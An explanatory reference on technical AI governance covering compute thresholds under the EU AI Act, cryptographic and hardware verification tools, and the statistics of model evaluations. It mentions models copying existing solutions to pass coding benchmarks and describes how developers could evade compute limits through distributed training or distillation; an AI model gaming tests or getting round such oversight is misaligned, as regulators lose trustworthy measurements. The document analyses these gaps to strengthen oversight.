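# The technical foundations of AI governance: what machine learning theory, statistics, cryptography, cybersecurity, and hardware and software engineering supply, and where they fall short

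## What technical AI governance is and which fields it draws on

Technical AI governance is the part of AI governance that relies on science and engineering. AI governance as a whole covers the processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI, and much of it belongs to law, politics and economics. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines the technical part as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI".

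The European Union's AI Act shows why lawmakers need such tools. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer then takes on extra duties. Somebody has to count those operations, or at least check the developer's count. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research and found many rules that depend on tools that are immature or do not exist. On training compute, it reported that nobody had a method for verifying whether a developer was training a large model at all.

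The field is young. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) gave one expert's estimate that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time people were doing technical AI governance work focused on large-scale AI risks. When Reuel, Bucknall and their co-authors searched two academic databases for papers on "technical" AI governance or regulation, they found no matching titles or abstracts. By July 2026, the programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in AI research, included a second workshop on the subject, according to *Summary* (2026), a review of workshop papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

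Technical AI governance differs in aim from AI safety research, which tries to make the systems themselves safer. For example, training a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs is safety work, while giving a regulator a way to check that the developer left the refusal filter on after launch is technical governance. The two fields overlap in places, and Reuel and colleagues concede that their chapter on security could belong to either.

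"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" describes three uses for technical work. It can *identify* a need for intervention, as when someone who tracks progress in video generation warns of convincing deepfakes before they spread. It can *inform* a choice between policies, since whether registration or disclosure works better may depend on technical details. It can also *enhance* the options by providing ways to enforce or comply with rules. For example, if auditors could test a model reliably through its ordinary question-and-answer interface, a law could require outside audits without forcing developers to hand over the model.

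The same paper sorts the field along two axes. One is a set of six capacities, things a regulator, auditor or researcher wants to be able to do.

| Capacity | Meaning | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Telling whether a model lacks an ability or the test failed to bring it out |
| Access | Letting outsiders work with models, data and computing resources at a tolerable cost to privacy | Auditing a private dataset without exposing the people in it |
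| Verification | Checking a specific claim about a system | Confirming that a developer trained a model on the dataset it declared |
| Security | Keeping unauthorised people from using or altering a system | Preventing theft of a model |
| Operationalization | Turning legal and ethical goals into procedures and standards | Finding a better trigger for regulation than training compute |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and what it affects | Collecting reports of incidents that never reach the press |

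The other axis has four targets: data, compute (chips and other hardware), models and algorithms, and deployment. Assessment, access, verification and security each apply to all four, while operationalization and monitoring are not tied to a particular target. Finding out what data went into a model is assessment, whereas verification checks a specific claim, such as "we trained this model on that dataset".

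### Which fields supply the tools

Reuel and colleagues list the problem areas by professional background so that readers can go straight to their own specialty. The table below counts the entries in that list, with an area counted once for each field it appears under.

| Field | Assessment | Access | Verification | Security | Operationalization | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
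| Machine learning theory | 7 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Cryptography | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Applied machine learning | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Hardware engineering | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The 82 entries cover 35 distinct problem areas, so the typical area needs more than one kind of specialist. Verifying what computation a data centre has run, for example, appears under five of the seven fields. By this count, cryptography is expected to help mostly with access and verification, and cybersecurity mostly with security.

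The list is meant to direct readers, so it doesn't reliably show how much a field matters, and it doesn't show whether the field's tools work. Mathematics and statistics have only four entries, none of them under reliable evaluation, even though nobody can put a margin of error on a test score without statistics. Evaluating AI agents, keeping track of systems that change after release, and mapping supply chains appear under no field, though all three plainly need technical people. The taxonomy beneath the list also rests on expert judgement, and the authors acknowledge that they had no ground truth to test it against.

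Researchers in these fields also don't always talk to the people who want their tools. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari (2026) complains that policy writers discuss devices without asking whether anyone can build them, while the engineering literature rarely covers governance.

### The basic concepts

*Training* sets the numbers inside a model using data, and *inference* runs the trained model on a new input. For example, a model might only multiply its input by one number, w, and have a single training example that pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. If w starts at 1, the model outputs 2. A standard training procedure (gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.1) changes w to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.984, approaching 3. If training stops at 2.984, inference multiplies each new input by that number, so an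 input of 5 gives 14.92.

Here w is the model's only *weight*. Large language models have billions of weights, but the same principle applies. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it again.

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as that multiplication. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, not a speed. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would take a little under twelve days.

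A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A fixed procedure turns a file of any size into a string of perhaps 64 characters, and the slightest change to the file produces a different string. With a good procedure, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so publishing a hash can act as a *commitment* to a particular file. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its model's weights in March and gives an auditor a file in June. If the June file produces the same hash, the auditor knows that it is the March file, and the developer has not had to make the weights public. The auditor cannot tell from the hash whether customers are using that model.

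Short secrets are easy to guess from their hashes. If the hidden answer is "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and compare, so the owner first adds a long random string. This matters for hashmarks, a proposal Reuel and colleagues describe in which the makers of a test publish hashes of the correct answers instead of the answers themselves.

A *digital signature* ties a statement to the holder of a secret key. If a testing laboratory signs the sentence "the model with this hash scored 71", anyone with the laboratory's public key can check the signature, and a developer who changes 71 to 91 invalidates it. The signature does not show that 71 was the right score, because a careless laboratory can sign a wrong result.

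A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a *verifier* that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual example, a *prover* wants to show a colour-blind verifier that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. A prover who couldn't see a difference would have to guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right every time. If every answer is right, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

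Researchers have applied the same idea to AI to prove, without revealing a model's weights, that an answer came from the weights an auditor examined. This takes a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in the cryptocurrency world often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely compact.

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. A hospital might rent a cloud server and send it encrypted patient records. The server's chip decrypts and processes the records inside the protected area, and the cloud company's staff see only encrypted data. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it is running, so the hospital can check the software before sending any records.

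Finally, a *threat model* describes who might attack a system, with what access and what resources. Encrypting a laptop's disk protects against a thief who steals it while it is switched off, but not against a colleague who has watched the owner type the password.

### Why a tool that works at home may fail in governance

The threat model in the hospital's case assumes that the cloud company wants the hospital's business and has little reason to take apart its own servers to get at the records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the physical security of today's trusted execution environments was not designed for untrusted operators, or for machines that run without inspection.

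Suppose a regulator relies on the same chip to show that a data centre has kept to a limit on training. The regulator must now guard against the operator, which has the chip on its premises for as long as it likes and may gain a great deal from a false report.

This difficulty extends beyond hardware. In governance, the party under examination often owns the machine, writes the code and profits from a wrong result, and few tools were developed under those conditions. A program that recognises AI training from a chip's pattern of activity may work well on ordinary customers, but a customer who wants to hide training can add noise or split the job between several accounts. Researchers publish test questions so that models can be compared on equal terms, but a developer can train on the questions to raise its score. Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning" in 2021 as evidence that a developer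 had done the computation behind a model, and later researchers showed how to forge that evidence with little computation.

A company may also reasonably fear that an inspector will leak its weights, and a government may fear greater harm from an inspector sent by a rival state. One of the papers that MIRI summarises therefore proposes monitoring equipment that does not require the auditors and the data centre's owner to trust each other.

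How much of this matters depends on who is being monitored. A listed company that faces fines and has thousands of employees who might reveal a violation is a different problem from a government hiding a military programme. Ansari observes that the EU's regime, the since-revoked US executive order on AI and the UK's voluntary arrangements all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. Self-reporting may be a tolerable start for domestic law, where a false report carries penalties, but it would hardly be adequate between rival states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider states determined to conceal violations, and expect both built-in chip features and external monitoring devices to remain open to circumvention until research progresses substantially.

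The rest of this reference applies four tests to each tool. The tests are this reference's own, not a published standard, but they have a forerunner in *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, which expressed hope for monitoring devices that were secure, privacy-preserving, cheap, tamper-indicating and tamper-proof.

1. The tool holds against the party under examination, given that party's access, skill and money.
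2. It keeps legitimate secrets, including the developer's weights, the users' data and the examiner's unpublished questions.
3. It is affordable at the scale of the largest models.
4. It gives a result that an outsider can check without taking anyone's word for it.

A method that does well on one test often does worse on another. A developer's own compute report takes little effort and exposes no secrets, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for it. Computing on encrypted data protects secrets very well, but Reuel and colleagues estimate that even the best current methods slow computation about a hundredfold, which would stretch the twelve-day run above to more than three years. A trusted execution environment adds far less overhead and can protect both sides' secrets, but it is vulnerable to an operator who has plenty of time to physically tamper with the hardware.

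A tool could pass all four and still serve a bad policy. Reuel and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism", meaning reliance on technical fixes alone for complex problems that are often about values. They write that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Technical fixes can also escape democratic oversight and create new problems. For example, a mechanism that lets a regulator detect large secret training runs might also let a government spy on people who use their chips lawfully.

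Some of the missing pieces are not technical. The AI Act asks developers to mitigate bias in their datasets, but Reuel, Soder and colleagues found no generally accepted account of what fairness requires in an AI system, and better measurement will not provide one. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about compute limits. Even if an inspector proves that a developer stayed below the permitted number of operations, someone must still work out whether models below that limit are safe enough.

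## Setting a training-compute threshold and checking a model against it

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is based on machine learning researchers' finding that language models predict text better when developers use more compute to train them. The improvement follows a fairly smooth curve, and researchers call the formulas for such curves *scaling laws*.

### From scaling laws to a legal line

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of one half costs 0.69 and certainty costs nothing. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (weights)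 and fitted a formula to their average losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated by the fit.

Some of the published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had skewed the data penalty by about 13%. The original constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply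 about 20.

Hoffmann and colleagues also used a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. It gives about 2.00 for Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Training the two models took roughly the same compute, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than seven points above Gopher.

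A law can use a single number because compute ties N and D together. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget C who wants a bigger model must train it on less data. The N that minimises the loss for a given C grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.51 with the corrected constants, so parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the same derivation and notes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale, because α and β are nearly equal. With the best N and D, the loss is E plus a term that shrinks as C^−0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E.

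That curve has no kink where models become dangerous, so it gives no reason to set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold is also about 17 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts large runs less accurately the further they are from the runs used to fit it.

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, a regulator could not reliably judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Loss is an average over all text, very little of which concerns toxins or breaking into computers, so two models with the same loss can differ a lot on those subjects. The formula also describes only *pretraining*, the long first phase of training on general data, and developers do a lot afterwards to make a model more useful. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*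 (2025), the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One of its examples is a program trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only play chess.

### Two ways to estimate compute

The Commission lets developers count either operations or hardware.

To count operations, multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and the pass backwards that corrects the weights costs about twice as much again. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

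6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same figure for the training budget. Text repeated in training counts each time it is used. One of the Commission's sample models trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion.

The formula's result for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, depends on whether all parameters are counted or only the active ones. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which tabulates the training compute of open models, counts only the active parameters. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 5.4 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission's version of the formula uses total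 parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, where the two counts are the same.

A hardware-based estimate of training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the running time and the *utilisation*, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Meta reported on 54 days of Llama's training on 16,384 H100 chips, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The Commission puts an H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second. The table shows how much the estimate changes with utilisation for that cluster and for a smaller, hypothetical one.

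| Utilisation | 16,384 H100s for 54 days | 4,096 H100s for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 3.0 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The larger run is over 10^25 in every row. For the smaller run, an inspector could know the exact chips and dates and still not know whether the developer had exceeded the threshold. The match at 50% between the first column and Llama's operation count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta gave the 54 days as a period over which it logged hardware failures, which may not be the whole run.

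An outsider who estimates training compute from a chip's peak speed will also be off by a factor of about two if they assume the wrong numerical precision. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both kinds equally.

### The thresholds and the counting rules

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
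| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Can generate language, or images or video from text | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Developer may rebut; Commission may designate models below the line | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Heaviest duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Aimed at large developers | Takes effect January 2027 |
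| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting to the government | Revoked January 2025 |

California requires transparency and incident reports and, according to Rahman, can fine a developer up to $1 million. The revoked federal order's lower threshold for biological data is worth remembering because it was tied to a particular danger.

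In the EU, a developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, provided the estimate is the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

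The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it builds a model by merging the weights of other models, it must count the compute used to train them. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, calculations repeated only to save memory, and the training of *reward models*, which score another model's answers. A developer that estimates compute from its hardware use must subtract any excluded work that ran on the same chips.

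According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original compute and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 instead.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but the developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission reviews the case. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still presents the risk they are meant to manage.

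The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The threshold is still in dispute, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated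 regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

### Why compute and capability drift apart

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Rahman attributes the figure of 3 to a 2024 study of pretraining alone. If the factor is 3, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. If it is 60, that drop would take about seven months. That range is too wide for a regulator to sensibly plan reviews of a threshold around it.

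Ansari reports that training compute for the leading systems has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, models below it are becoming more capable. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as some experts recommend, would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to "the most advanced models", a standard that changes every few months, but presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed number.

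Developers also devote a growing share of their effort to work after pretraining. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The formula 6ND is a poor estimate of compute for this phase, because the model may generate a lot of text that is never used to update its weights. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and an outsider cannot easily learn how many tokens the developer generated.

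Compute used to answer users' questions (inference) doesn't count towards the threshold, although any further training by the developer after release does. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and giving them more time can make them more capable. Rahman notes that developers can get some of the effect of a bigger training run by using more compute for inference. Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor inference if it makes models dangerously capable, though he adds that dangerous amounts of inference may require large clusters that a strict regime would already monitor.

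With *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the parent), and the Commission doesn't count the parent's training compute toward the student's total. For example, a 400-billion-parameter parent that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train might generate a trillion tokens of private training text, using another 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A 30-billion-parameter student then trains on ten trillion tokens, including those, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold, although it may have acquired much of what made the parent worth regulating. Counting all of the parent's training compute would also be absurd, since even a small, harmless student would be assigned the full amount.

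OpenAI's 2025 releases show the drift among leading models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Rahman cites Epoch's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If that is right, OpenAI's flagship model exceeded the EU's threshold but not California's.

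### Splitting a training run across many sites

The drift happens even when everyone is honest. Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulates what a developer could do if it wanted to hide. He assumes that a government requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This limit comes from an international agreement MIRI has proposed and is far stricter than any current law. The developer has about two years, keeps every site under the limit, and links the sites by ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

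A family of methods called DiLoCo makes such training possible. In the basic version, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites share compressed summaries of what changed and average them. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation. Small sites also lack the memory for very large models, so the developer trains a smaller model for much longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates both losses from published experiments. The last column below gives, for each result, the size of a well-planned run in one data centre that would produce an equally good model.

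| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent single-site run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.80 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold and produce models as capable as the current frontier. His figures support the first claim better than the second, because a developer who spends $3.8 billion on distributed training gets a model about as good as one trained in an ordinary data centre with a fifth of the compute.

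The estimates at the top of the table are also long extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to models of at most 16 billion parameters on at most 16 sites or groups of sites. Under more cautious assumptions about one method of spreading a model over several sites, the quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites is 49% lower. He also assumes that the developer can find more good training text than the open web has so far supplied. On the other hand, the most recent large experiment compressed its messages about nine times more than his original model allowed, with almost no loss of quality. The estimate for 10^25 needs much less extrapolation, and a company or a state could easily afford $31 million.

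Evading today's thresholds does not take this much effort. The EU and California have no registry of small clusters that a developer would need to avoid, and a developer willing to break the law could report a false number. The simulation tests whether a much stricter regime would close that gap, and Rahman concludes that a limit on cluster size would not do so alone.

He recommends limiting memory as well as computing speed. A developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and the cost of reaching 10^25 would rise by roughly half. More sites also mean more purchases and more staff who might report the project. He therefore proposes rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which pays 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. He also recommends a registry of chips with checks on their location, and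 inspections at short notice. He rejects caps on internet speed because they would be an extreme burden on everyone else, and thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little. He rates whistleblower schemes as weak against a state, and none of the other recommended measures above "medium".

### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. They want a quick way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, so developers have to plan them ahead and can work out the total compute before the model exists. A capability test would more directly measure what the law is meant to address, but it needs a model to test. The Commission also points out that compute is simple for small companies to estimate, and most of them will be far below the threshold.

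This defence is good where crossing the threshold only brings paperwork and testing, but weaker under the regime Barnett considers, in which governments ban training above a threshold. The threshold for a ban has to be lower than the compute needed to train any dangerous model, so each gain in efficiency forces governments to lower it and monitor smaller clusters. Barnett writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model.

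Outsiders can rarely check the training compute that a developer reports. They can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but they have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. With a closed model, they have to rely on the developer for both numbers.

The EU can correct mistakes in both directions, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25. The second remedy is weaker. Developers caught by mistake have good reason to come forward with evidence, but the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone about its compute, so the Commission would have to learn of the model from its scientific panel, published test results or an accident.

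## Measuring what a model can do

A compute threshold can at best pick out the models that deserve a closer look, which is usually an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. The evaluator first has to decide which kinds of program to consider, how serious a flaw must be, and how much human help the model may have. She can't test every program, so she collects 200 with known flaws. She tries to get the model's best performance on them, scores each attempt, and estimates the margin of error for the overall score. Each of these steps can go wrong, and the margin of error doesn't reflect mistakes made in the early ones.

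Evaluators call the attempt to get a model's best performance *elicitation*. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators run it inside a *harness*, software that lets it use tools and shows it the results. The choice of harness can change the score a lot. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with a proprietary one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The lower score is better for comparing developers on equal terms, but a regulator who fears misuse should care more about the higher one, since a determined user will look for the best tools available.

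METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries out harnesses on a small set of development tasks and then runs the model on a separate, larger set, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Keeping the two sets apart stops the evaluator from tuning the harness to the test. The evaluator also needs suitable access to the model, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests may score zero on a hacking test even if it can hack. A later section covers access.

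### How much a score can vary by chance

Suppose the model finds the flaw in 140 of the 200 programs, a score of 70%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool of questions that the evaluator could have asked. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. Its *standard error*, the typical size of the sampling error, is

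√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 6.4 points here, so the interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of them wrong. If the 200 questions came from 40 passages and the model always got all five right or all five wrong, the test would provide only as much information as 40 independent questions, and the standard error would be 7.2 points. Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Miller recalculated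 the standard errors of three popular tests to allow for such clusters. On one reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34, about three times as large. On a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in many languages, it nearly doubled.

Testing two models on the same questions lets the evaluator estimate the difference between them more precisely without adding questions. Suppose a newer model scores 76% on the 200 programs. If she treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from −2.7 to 14.7 points, so the newer model might be no better. Suppose also that both models succeeded on 130 programs and both failed on 38, while the newer model alone succeeded on 22 and the older one alone on 10. Only the 32 programs where the results differed are evidence of which model is better. An interval based on the differences program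 by program runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points, which is decent evidence of an improvement.

Detecting a small difference between two models requires a large test. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary between attempts. In another of his examples, which has 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

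Many of the tests that matter most for frontier models are much smaller, because expert questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, give the example of a benchmark of 75 machine learning competitions. The formula above relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of 100-question tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 0 of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the evaluator were certain that the model could never succeed. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a simple Bayesian method. For 0 correct out of 20, both put the upper limit on the true score at about 16%.

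The same problem comes up when a regulator hopes to see no failures. Suppose a developer tests a safeguard 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The test therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate just under 1%, which at 100 million uses a day would mean nearly a million failures. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. Even this assumes that the trials resemble real use, but people who want a safeguard to fail will search for inputs that defeat it. A mathematical guarantee over all inputs, the subject of the next section, would not depend on sampling.

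### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test can give a precise score and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure, and psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of this. The questions should cover all the important parts of the property. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same property, and less strongly with scores on tests of different properties. They should also predict performance outside the test.

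A regulator might use a multiple-choice virology exam to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A high score shows that the model knows a lot of virology. Making a weapon would also take laboratory skill and the ability to notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and the exam may test neither. The regulator could check the exam's validity by seeing whether models with higher scores help people more in harmless laboratory work.

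*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the makers of AI benchmarks deal with this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts selected and reviewed the final 445.

| Practice | Share of benchmark papers |
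|---|---|
| Defined the property they claimed to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for properties whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many took at least some questions from data that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles larger ones.

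The review has its own limits. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because Bean and colleagues searched conference papers, they may also have missed tests that companies publish on their own, which regulators often have to rely on.

### Broken questions

Even well-chosen tasks give misleading scores if the answer key is wrong. In 2026, audits found serious errors in two of the most prominent tests of frontier models.

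SWE-bench Pro takes coding tasks from the history of real software projects. The model has to add a feature, and hidden tests check whether its code works. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), as a replacement for one that had become contaminated. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, working separately with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so more may be broken.

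Some of the hidden tests rejected correct code because it didn't match details the instructions never mentioned. Others were so lax that they accepted incomplete work. These errors push scores in both directions, so adding a few points can't correct them. The best models' pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Some models may not have solved the tasks at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied existing solutions from the projects' records.

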